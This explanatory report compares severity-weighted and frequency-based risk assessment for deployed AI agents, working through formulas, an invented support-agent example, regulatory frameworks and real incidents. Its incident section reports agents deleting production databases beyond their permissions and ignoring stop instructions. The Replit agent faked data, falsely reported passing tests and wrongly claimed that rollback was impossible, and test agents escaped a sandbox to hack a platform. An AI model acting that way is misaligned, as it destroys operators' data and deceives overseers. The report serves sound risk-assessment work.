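# Severity-Weighted and Frequency-Based Risk Assessment for Deployed AI Agents

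## Error rates, severity and the risk of an agent that acts

Severity-weighted and frequency-based assessment are two ways to judge the risk of a deployed AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, over several steps, with limited human review. A frequency-based assessment mainly measures how often the agent fails and counts all failures equally. A severity-weighted assessment also accounts for how much harm the failures do or could do. The two methods can rate the same agent very differently, and a company's choice between them will often change which repairs it works on.

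An agent differs from a chatbot in having tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. The language model at the centre works in a loop of planning a step, acting with its tools, observing the outcome and planning again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) does not count a system without that loop as an agent. An action here means one tool call that reads or changes something outside the model, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or deleting a record.

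### Wrong answers and wrong actions

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) compare an AI agent with a bank's credit model. The credit model produces a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default, which a loan officer or another system then uses. Before a bad number causes a loss, there is usually time to review it and reverse the decision. With an agent there may be no such time, because its output is itself an action, such as a payment or a deletion. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that it is much more important to measure how irreversible and far-reaching an action's consequences are than to measure the size of the model's mistake.

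The line between advising and acting isn't sharp. Wrong answers can also cost money. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite the Air Canada chatbot, which harmed a customer who relied on its incorrect information about bereavement fares. And an agent that needs a person's consent for every action is, for this purpose, close to an adviser. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant if someone reviews its work but unacceptable if nobody does.

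Risk also builds up with the number of steps between reviews. If each step carries a chance *h* of a harmful action, and the agent takes *T* steps, Nagaraj and Lee put the chance of at least one harmful action at

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

In the simulation, the everyday chance of financial harm is 0.4% per step. The chance of at least one such harm is then about 4.7% over twelve steps and 9.2% over twenty-four, so an agent that looks very safe at each step can still go wrong in a fair share of its sessions.

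Drastic actions are nonetheless a small part of what agents do. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or simulated. Still, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls, and Anthropic warns that a single error among the rare, riskier actions can have significant consequences.

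### What the two assessments measure

An error rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail, which can be sessions, tasks or tool calls. Tests of agents mostly report its complement, an average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues object that such an average gives a harmless formatting error the same weight as a deleted file.

Severity is the size of the harm if a given failure happens. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard that engineers know as MIL-STD-882E, defines risk as a combination of the severity of a mishap and its probability. Rabanser and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both turn that combination into a product: the probability of a violation times its expected severity. Where harm has a price, the same idea gives an expected loss, which is the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by its cost, summed over all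 kinds:

Expected loss = *p*₁ × *c*₁ + *p*₂ × *c*₂ + … + *p*ₙ × *c*ₙ

If a failure can happen many times in a period, *p* is the expected number of times it happens. The result is a long-run average, and few single years will match it.

Some harm is hard to value in money. The military standard deals with this by sorting mishaps into four severity levels. A mishap belongs to a level if it could meet any one of that level's criteria.

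| Severity level | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
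| Negligible | Injury or illness without a lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

These are the 2012 definitions. The version now in force is Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

Reversibility already appears in the environmental column, and it matters a great deal for agents. It means whether someone can undo the effects of an action, how long that would take and what it would cost. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, separates the technical question of whether anyone can restore the data from the practical question of whether anyone can take back the consequences in the world. A company can delete a misdirected message from its own server, but the recipient has still read it. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a scheme for classifying agent actions, reversibility depends on backups and recovery commands that the company running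 the agent has to supply, so the same delete command may be a nuisance at one firm and permanent at another. The paper presents reversibility as a complement to severity, which seems right, because an action can be irreversible and still do no damage, as with most sent emails.

Blast radius is the records, accounts, systems or money that one failure can reach before something stops it. It is separate from how bad the harm is at each point the failure reaches. In *AURA-Eval*'s examples, leaking login credentials to a thousand people instead of one changes the scale of the action but not its intrinsic harm, whereas transferring $500,000 instead of $500 changes the intrinsic harm.

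Then there is detectability, or how likely someone is to notice a failure in time to limit the harm. Detection and reversibility work together, and Nagaraj and Lee show how by borrowing a formula from banking. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the share of the money it would fail to recover, times the amount outstanding. For an agent they write

Expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

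Severity given harm is the magnitude of the harm times (1 − ψ). Recoverability, ψ, is the chance of detecting the failure in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If the company has a 50% chance of detecting the failure in time and can then always repair the damage, ψ is 0.5 and the expected severity halves. If repair is impossible, ψ is zero no matter how good the monitoring is.

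Multiplying the averages of the three factors understates the average loss when the factors get worse together. This can happen when an attacker tricks an agent into harmful actions and also suppresses the alarms and widens the agent's access. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of customer-service agents, which used illustrative parameters, multiplying the separate averages gave $838 a session, while the true mean was $1,775.

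The last term, the tail, refers to the rare outcomes with the largest losses. An average can look acceptable even when the tail is terrible. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score for this reason, since an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a good average score.

### A support agent with four ways to fail

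In this invented example, a company's customer-support agent handles 1,000,000 sessions a year. The agent can file tickets, issue refunds, send out customer data and edit the customer database, and it fails in four ways.

| Failure | Times a year | Cost each time | Expected loss a year | Share of failures | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misfiled ticket | 20,000 | $5 | $100,000 | 87% | 3% |
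| B: wrong refund | 3,000 | $60 | $180,000 | 13% | 5% |
| C: one customer's data sent to another | 10 | $20,000 | $200,000 | 0.04% | 6% |
| D: bulk deletion of 300,000 customer records | 1 | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 | 0.004% | 86% |
| All failures | 23,011 | | $3,480,000 | 100% | 100% |

The cost of D assumes that the company recovers nothing, and works out at $10 a record.

The error rate is 23,011 failures in a million sessions, or 2.3%. The expected loss is $3.48 million a year, or $3.48 a session. The two totals come mostly from different failures. Misfiled tickets make up 87% of the failures but 3% of the loss, while the bulk deletion is one of the 23,011 failures and accounts for 86% of the loss.

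If the engineers halved the number of misfiled tickets, the error rate would drop from 2.3% to 1.3%, and the expected loss would fall by $50,000, or 1.4%. Halving the chance of a bulk deletion instead would reduce the expected loss by $1.5 million, or 43%, while leaving the error rate at 2.3%.

On the military scale, the deletion is critical and the other three failures are negligible, even though sending out a customer's data costs 4,000 times as much as misfiling a ticket. Those thresholds suit military systems, but a support department would want much lower ones. The Department of Defense allows tailored definitions with formal approval.

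The example is deliberately lopsided, but its general pattern is plausible. When Rabanser and colleagues ran agents through simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and high-severity violations were rare. The invented rate of one deletion a year is an average, so the actual number will vary by chance. If deletions occur independently of one another, about 37% of years will have none. In such a year the company loses around $480,000, and its accounts don't show the $3 million that deletions cost in an average year.

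### The uses of each approach

Counting failures is most useful when a company wants to know whether something has changed. The support agent misfiles about 55 tickets a day, so if a repair halves that number, the engineers will see it within days. They could not check a repair to the deletion problem this way, because a year could easily pass without a deletion whether or not the repair had worked (the chance is 37% at the old rate and 61% at half that rate). Pan and colleagues want companies to track failure rates in the field so that they can compare performance before and after each fix.

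An error count needs a suitable denominator. Pan and colleagues studied 479 cases in which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during road tests in California. Ranking the companies by raw count gave a different order from ranking them by events per mile. For an agent, the denominator would be sessions, hours of work or tool calls. With a suitable denominator, an error rate also has the advantage that people don't have to agree on how much harm each failure does.

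Severity-weighting also depends on counts, since every term in expected loss includes a frequency, and the Department of Defense generally prefers measured rates to verbal estimates where suitable data exist. Severity-weighting is particularly useful for deciding where to spend effort, and a company can start before the agent has failed. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes how Anthropic's security team reviews an agent by asking what untrusted content it reads, what actions it can take, how large the blast radius is and how well staff can observe it. The team's questions do not include an error rate. For one agent that helps with security incidents, the worst outcome the reviewers could construct was some mildly sensitive log lines ending up in a restricted chat channel, and they were comfortable with that.

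The answer depends most on the numbers that people know least well. Nagaraj and Lee point out that harmful actions are rare and that attackers work to make any past estimate of their frequency obsolete. In the support example, suppose the bulk deletion happens once in ten years. The total expected loss is $780,000 instead of $3.48 million, and the deletion's share falls from 86% to 38%. It is still the largest item, and it would have to happen only once in thirty years to cost the company as little as misfiled tickets do. But a firm with one year of records has little evidence of which rate is right.

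Setting prices is the other difficulty. Nagaraj and Lee say no exchange rate between an exposed customer record, a dollar and a breach of compliance rules is defensible, and they think that fixing one hides a value judgement in a constant. The $20,000 assigned to sending one customer's data to another is such a constant. If each of the ten data leaks were priced at $300,000 instead, together they would match the bulk deletion in assigned cost, while the error rate would still be 2.3%.

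## What current frameworks require and what their metrics count

A company that adopts a published framework for AI risk gets a definition of risk, rules about when it must act, and often some metrics to track. These may not agree, so an audit should compare them. For example, a framework can define risk by severity and probability while its users track an error rate, which doesn't measure severity. A quick test is to imagine two agents with the same error rate, one that can at worst misfile a ticket and another that can also delete the customer database. The auditor then checks which parts of the framework treat them differently.

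### Severity in the definitions

Current AI frameworks mostly define risk by severity as well as frequency. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, likewise combines an event's probability with the magnitude of its consequences. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, calls for an assessment of both consequences and likelihood.

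But a company can't tell from a definition what to measure. Khoo, Foo and Lee, in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, object that the AI Act and the NIST framework set out principles without specific technical measures for identifying, assessing and managing risks. Companies therefore have to choose many of their own thresholds and metrics, and they can leave severity out of either.

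### What triggers a duty under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the Act requires the providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
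- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights

A single serious incident must be reported, whatever the system's error rate. Severity also affects the deadline. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a reprint of the law, a provider normally has at most 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

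If these rules covered the support agent from the first section, its 23,000 misfiled tickets and wrong refunds would probably need no reports. Each of the ten data leaks might need one, because a breach of fundamental-rights duties doesn't have to be "serious" to be reportable, and EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. The bulk deletion is harder to classify because Article 3 sets no monetary threshold for serious harm to property, and it isn't obvious that deleted records are property.

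The rules probably don't cover the support agent, though. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer service chatbots, spam filters and computer games among the applications that present no particular risks.

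The Act puts the two imaginary agents in the same category because both do customer service, although only one has permission to delete the database. Sorting by use roughly reflects severity, since a mistake in a court or a school can seriously harm a person, but it is a poor guide to the damage an agent can do with its tools.

The reporting duty in Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, but it seems doubtful that it will have much practical effect before December 2027. Shortly before the August date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as limited to Chapter III of the Act, which does not contain Article 73. However,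 the amended Act also excludes most high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

The European Commission's final guide to incident reporting is also late. It was due in August 2025, but the Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced a draft and a reporting template in September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted in July 2026 that the Commission had still not published the final version.

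Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act uses accuracy, consistency and robustness as proxies for performance. They argue that all three suit agents badly, though robustness suits them best. The two imaginary agents could get identical scores on all three.

### A threshold that can remove rare disasters

Khoo and colleagues offer a more practical method, the Agentic Risk & Capability framework, which comes largely from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. A team lists the risks that apply to its agent and scores each from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. The organisation sets a minimum for each score, and risks that meet both minimums need explicit controls.

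In one worked example, 38 risks apply to a research assistant. With minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 remain, and the team has 17 controls to adopt or adapt. In the other, a coding agent starts with 48 risks, and the company, which is more cautious, sets both minimums at 3, leaving 25.

The method keeps the list of risks manageable, and severity is half of the scoring. The trouble is that a risk has to reach both minimums. Read literally, the rule drops a catastrophic risk if it is rare enough. For the support agent, a team might reasonably choose these scores:

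| Failure | Impact | Likelihood | Reaches 3 on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: misfiled ticket | 1 | 5 | No |
| B: wrong refund | 2 | 5 | No |
| C: one customer's data sent to another | 4 | 2 | No |
| D: bulk deletion | 5 | 1 | No |

All four failures fall below even the more cautious company's minimums, and an expected loss of $3.48 million a year requires no explicit control.

The result could be better in practice. The table treats likelihood as a rate per session, but Khoo and colleagues use it more loosely. They give the coding agent's risk of deleting database files a 4 for likelihood because other coding tools have failed that way, even though they call such failures "relatively rare and not easily reproduced". A team that followed this example would also give the bulk deletion a 4 and keep it on the list. The framework also includes some basic controls for every agent and a review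 of the risk that remains after controls. Still, keeping the most severe failure on the list shouldn't depend on how someone interprets "likelihood". An organisation could avoid this by keeping every risk with the top impact score, however unlikely.

### Twelve metrics for reliability

Rabanser and colleagues provide a detailed example of routine metrics for agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the airline simulation from the first section, the agent changes bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

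Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | Metrics | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | How much repeated attempts at a task differ |
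| Robustness | Tool faults, changed environment, reworded instructions | Success rate under the disturbance, relative to the normal success rate |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | How well the agent's confidence matches its actual success |
| Safety | Compliance, harm severity | Share of tasks without a violation, and how bad the violations are |

Only the last of the twelve metrics, harm severity, depends on how much damage a failure does. The others can still be informative. Outcome consistency, for example, is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that the agent completes in all five attempts scores 1, while four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. A task that it always fails also scores 1, because the outcome is always the same. This helps a company tell an agent with a fixed set of weaknesses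 from one that fails unpredictably.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, and many still did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates, improved noticeably.

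On safety, the most recent leading models committed far fewer violations on τ-bench, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity. But each model made only five attempts at each of 26 tasks, or 130 ordinary runs, so a failure that happens once in a million sessions would almost certainly not appear.

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out so that good averages don't hide rare disasters, and they treat any deterioration in the safety metrics as a breach of a hard constraint. The reasoning is sound, but it leaves the overall score with no measure of severity. The two imaginary agents would get the same score if they behaved alike in every other way. A company that copied only that score onto its dashboard would leave out the safety constraint.

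### A test of the safety score

The separate safety score does include severity:

Safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

The first factor is the share of tasks with at least one violation. The second is the average severity of those tasks, weighting low-severity violations at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and high ones at 1.0. If a task has several violations, only the worst one counts.

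Suppose one agent commits a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks and no others. Its score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. A second agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of its tasks and no others gets the same score, 1 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.99. If the low-severity violations are slightly wrong refunds and the high-severity ones are deleted databases, most companies would prefer the first agent.

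The weights cause this result because the worst possible violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. In the support example, the bulk deletion costs 600,000 times as much as a misfiled ticket.

Rabanser and colleagues compress the scale further when they assign the weights. GPT-4o reads the record of each run and rates errors from 0 to 10. Its instructions suggest 1.5 to 3 for a wrong output, 6 to 8 for exposing personal data and 8.5 to 10 for destructive operations. Scores from 1.5 to 5.5 become "low", those above 5.5 and up to 8 become "medium", and those above 8 become "high". Exposing personal data therefore weighs as much as two wrong outputs.

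The table below applies these weights to the support agent. It assumes that each failure happens in a separate session and that misfiled tickets and wrong refunds are both low-severity.

| Failure | Times a year | Weight | Weighted count | Share of weighted count | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misfiled ticket | 20,000 | 0.25 | 5,000 | 87% | 3% |
| B: wrong refund | 3,000 | 0.25 | 750 | 13% | 5% |
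| C: one customer's data sent to another | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.09% | 6% |
| D: bulk deletion | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.02% | 86% |

Misfiled tickets make up 87% of the weighted count, the same as their share of the plain error count. The agent's safety score is 0.994244. Eliminating bulk deletions would raise it to 0.994245, while halving the misfiled tickets would raise it to 0.996744. For this agent, the severity-weighted score leads to the same priorities as the error rate.

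The harm metric can also be misleading when used alone. It equals one minus the average severity of the tasks with violations, so it is about 0.75 for the support agent. If the engineers fixed every misfiled ticket and every wrong refund, only the ten data leaks and the deletion would be left. Their average severity would be higher, so the harm metric would fall to about 0.45. A company that treated any fall in this metric as a breach would block a real improvement. The combined safety score would correctly rise.

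Rabanser and colleagues also present the τ-bench violations in a better way, with a chart of the number at each severity level. The agent with 4% low-severity violations and the agent with 1% high-severity violations look clearly different on it. A company could chart its own agent's violations this way and set a separate limit for the top level. It would still have to decide which violations belong in that level, and a single top level would still group a $50,000 loss with a $3 million one.

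### The case for counting errors

Error counts still have advantages over severity scores, and the first is that a company can measure them quickly. From a random sample of 10,000 sessions, fewer than the support agent handles in four days, the company could estimate the agent's 2.3% error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. The same sample has a 99% chance of containing no bulk deletion, so the company would need other methods to estimate that risk.

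Counts also leave less room for judgement than severity ratings. In τ-bench, a program marks the agent as having succeeded or failed by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. The severity ratings come from a language model, which Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. People's ratings have a similar weakness. Khoo and colleagues rate the impact of their coding agent deleting database files as 3 out of 5 because its apps only go into a staging environment, a test area that real customers don't use. If a team short of time changed the 3 to a 2, the risk would drop below the minimum with no change to the agent.

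This kind of pressure can also affect a count, because someone has to decide what an error is. Even an automatic check can be wrong, as the 24 faulty airline tasks show, for instance when its answer key is wrong. But a team can correct an answer key once and then apply it to every agent in the same way.

Counting is particularly useful for catching small errors that add up. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. No single sale would have appeared on a list of serious incidents, but by the end of the month the machine had lost money.

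The same could happen to the support agent. If a model update raised the share of sessions with a misfiled ticket from 2% to 6%, each mistake would still cost only $5, and staff might not think any one of them worth reporting. Over a year, the extra 40,000 mistakes would cost $200,000, as much as all the data leaks together. The change would show up in the error rate within a day or so. The safety score would also fall, but it counts only the worst violation in each task, so it would not reflect small errors that add up within one session.

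Rabanser and colleagues point out that software reliability engineering began with counting defects and estimating failure rates, and developed formal models later. They think agents are at a similar stage, since researchers have not yet agreed on what counts as a failure or what range of tasks an agent should face.

Finally, a count of minor violations can give early warning of a severe one. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has given a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so no harm results, and a comparison of the final database with the expected one would record a success. But someone who guessed a booking reference could gain access to another person's booking in the same way.

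The support agent's ten data leaks a year are too few to show quickly whether a repair has worked. If the agent also skipped 2,000 identity checks a year, or about 38 a week, the engineers could tell within a few weeks whether they had halved that number. They would first need to examine past leaks to find out whether skipped checks had caused them.

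## What severe agent failures have looked like

The support agent's bulk deletion is invented, but between July 2025 and July 2026 AI agents deleted at least three real production databases, the live databases that businesses run on. The people involved in two of these cases published accounts detailed enough to work out how far the damage reached, how soon someone noticed, and how much of the data was recovered. The accounts also give some idea of whether an error rate would have been a warning.

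### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody is meant to change the code, and after eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr hadn't realised that the app kept its test and live data in a single database.

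Lemkin discovered the deletion when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain why, as Athrappully reported in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (2025). He was still calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used on 17 July, and he posted about the deletion on 18 July, so he probably discovered it within a day or so.

The agent then told Lemkin, falsely, that a rollback was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote on 19 July that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Replit's chief executive also said that the company had backups and a one-click restore. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover in a day.

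Before Lemkin found the deletion, he had complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. An error rate that counted those violations would have given him good reason to keep the agent away from live data. Counting failed software tests would have been much less useful, because the agent was also claiming that tests had passed when they hadn't.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

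PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor was working on a routine task in the company's test environment. According to founder Jer Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion request. Within nine seconds, this deleted the production database and the backups Railway stored on the same volume. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old.

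Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but it was already too late to prevent the data loss. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, confirms that the customer has all of its data again. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion like this one, but the interface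 the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay there too.

Crane writes that every Railway token had full power over the account, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds that Crane's company, PocketOS, could have used. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, the token PocketOS had created to manage domain names could also delete the production database.

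An error rate would probably have given no warning here. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent had been failing often, and it was running on a leading model with written rules against destructive commands. The size of the loss depended on the token's permissions, the location of the backups and the lack of a delay, none of which a count of coding mistakes measures. Other users' experiences, several of which Crane lists, would have been more informative. In one case from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and a Cursor agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.

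Crane also quotes a message in which the agent, asked for its reasons, listed the rules it had broken. This message is weak evidence about the cause of the failure. A language model can write a plausible explanation even when it is wrong, and the Replit agent was just as confident when it wrongly ruled out a rollback.

### The same action with different losses

The third deletion happened in July 2026. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. The title, which means "The database is destroyed. I am to blame," is the agent's own report of the mistake. Backups saved only part of the data.

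The agents did much the same thing in all three cases. Two owners recovered everything and the third did not, which seems to have been due to differences in their backups. All three also had a weak boundary between test and live systems, which a company can check for before any failure occurs.

Agents have also caused large losses through outages and runaway spending. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a report for the data security company Cyera, describes an outage at Amazon Web Services that began when a coding agent decided to "delete and recreate" part of a production environment. The outage lasted about 13 hours and affected the systems that customers use to analyse their costs. In another case, an agent adding information to a dataset got stuck in a loop and made 2.3 million calls to a paid service over a weekend, which cost $47,000.

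| Case | Action | Reach | Time to notice | Recovered | Would an error rate have warned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a production database during a code freeze | About 2,400 records | Probably a day or so | Apparently everything, a day later | Yes, if it counted broken rules |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a production database and its attached backups | Three months of bookings for many car rental firms | Under 10 minutes | Everything, after three days | Probably not |
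| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Deleted a production database that it took for a test one | One developer's live data | Unclear, but the agent reported it | Part of the data | Unclear |
| Amazon Web Services | Deleted and recreated part of a production environment | Cost-analysis systems | Unclear | Service, after about 13 hours | Unclear |
| Weekend loop | Made 2.3 million paid calls | A $47,000 bill | Up to a weekend | Unclear | Probably not, if the calls succeeded |

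The weekend loop is the hardest of these failures for an error rate to detect. The calls cost about two cents each, and all of them may have worked as the service intended. If so, the error rate per call would have stayed close to zero all weekend, and the agent would have looked better the more calls it made.

Several of these failures were also too quick for a person to interrupt. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, someone who took 20 seconds to notice and react would have lost more than 9,000 files.

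One incident is not in the table because it happened during a test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had broken out of a closed-off internal evaluation, reached the open internet without human direction and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) names the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and an internal research prototype. Companies normally measure error rates in evaluations like this one, so a risk assessment that starts at deployment would leave out any harm done during them.

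### Two collections of incidents

Individual cases don't show which failures are typical, so some researchers have tried to compile larger sets of cases. For *The CASE Framework* (2026), Telukunta, Lilis and Baron screened 363 candidate incidents and kept 62. Each incident had to involve a system that planned and used tools over several steps, and the account had to explain how the failure happened. Thirty-five came from the AI Incident Database, a public archive built largely from news reports. Another 26 came from vendors' own reports and researchers' disclosures, and one came from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Five date from 2023, nine from 2024, 37 from 2025 and 11 from the first seven months of 2026.

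The researchers sorted the incidents by the safeguard that should have stopped them:

- 52 (84%) were failures that a well-designed single agent would have avoided
- 7 (11%) arose from interaction between agents
- 2 (3%) got past a human overseer who lacked the capacity or authority to act
- 1 (2%) came from operations, such as missing monitoring or rollback

The 84% is partly a product of the method, which assigns each incident to the earliest safeguard that could have stopped it, and the single-agent layer comes first. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on the finding that 51 of the 62 incidents (82%) involved more than one of the four layers.

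AI models coded the incidents, and the first author settled disagreements. When Claude Opus 4.8 coded them twice with differently worded prompts, Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa fell to 0.643 when a GPT-5.6 model was the second coder. Most disagreements were about whether a system counted as an autonomous agent, and settling them raised the total from 50 incidents to 62.

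The models agreed much less about which additional layers an incident involved, with an average overlap of 0.173 (1 would mean identical lists). The 82% figure depends on those additional labels, so it is less reliable than it looks. None of the four categories measures harm, which is a more basic limit for a severity assessment.

Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions. They cleaned and sorted the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to companies, of which 188 involved direct harm and no outside attacker.

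The report's categories give a rough picture of the harm.

| Category | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or extra privileges | 59 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 |
| Silent corruption, such as invented records or false test results | 23 |
| Financial harm | 19 |

These add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and the report doesn't explain the difference. It also mentions three separate incidents with a bill of exactly $47,000, including the weekend loop. That could be a coincidence, or it could be one story that people retold with different details. Cyera sells a product for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in a large number. This doesn't mean the cases are made up, but the figure of 188 is best read as a rough count in the low hundreds.

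Like an error rate, the total gives every case the same weight. Among the report's examples, an agent moving about $1,446 between two of a user's trading accounts without permission counts as one incident, and so does the PocketOS deletion, which disrupted many businesses at once.

The two collections also show different trends. In Telukunta and colleagues' collection, incidents fell from about three a month in 2025 to 1.6 a month in 2026. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025, or about 2.5 a month, followed by a sharp increase from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. The choice of sources probably explains much of this difference. Halamish and Tokarev accepted complaints that users had posted online, which appear within hours, whereas Telukunta and colleagues required accounts with enough technical detail to classify. Both used the AI Incident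 Database, so adding their totals together would count some incidents twice.

### A survey of executives

Surveys can capture failures that companies never publish. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in 19 industries between January and April 2026. Their organisations had average annual revenue of $14.4 billion. They reported an average of 54 AI agent incidents in the previous 12 months, of which 17% were of high severity. This is about nine severe incidents per organisation per year, far more than the public collections suggest.

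The definitions make these numbers hard to use. In the press release for the study, IBM (2026) defines an incident as an unintended or harmful occurrence that required human correction. By that definition, the invented support agent alone could have 23,000 incidents a year, since someone has to refile each misfiled ticket and correct each wrong refund. The executives must have applied a higher threshold or reported only the incidents that had reached them, and they probably didn't all use the same threshold.

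High severity means that an incident took more than four hours to contain. Containment time is easier to measure than harm, but the two can differ greatly. An incident in which an agent misfiled a batch of tickets would count as high severity if it took five hours to stop, while the nine-second PocketOS deletion might not if the company considered it contained when the deletion ended.

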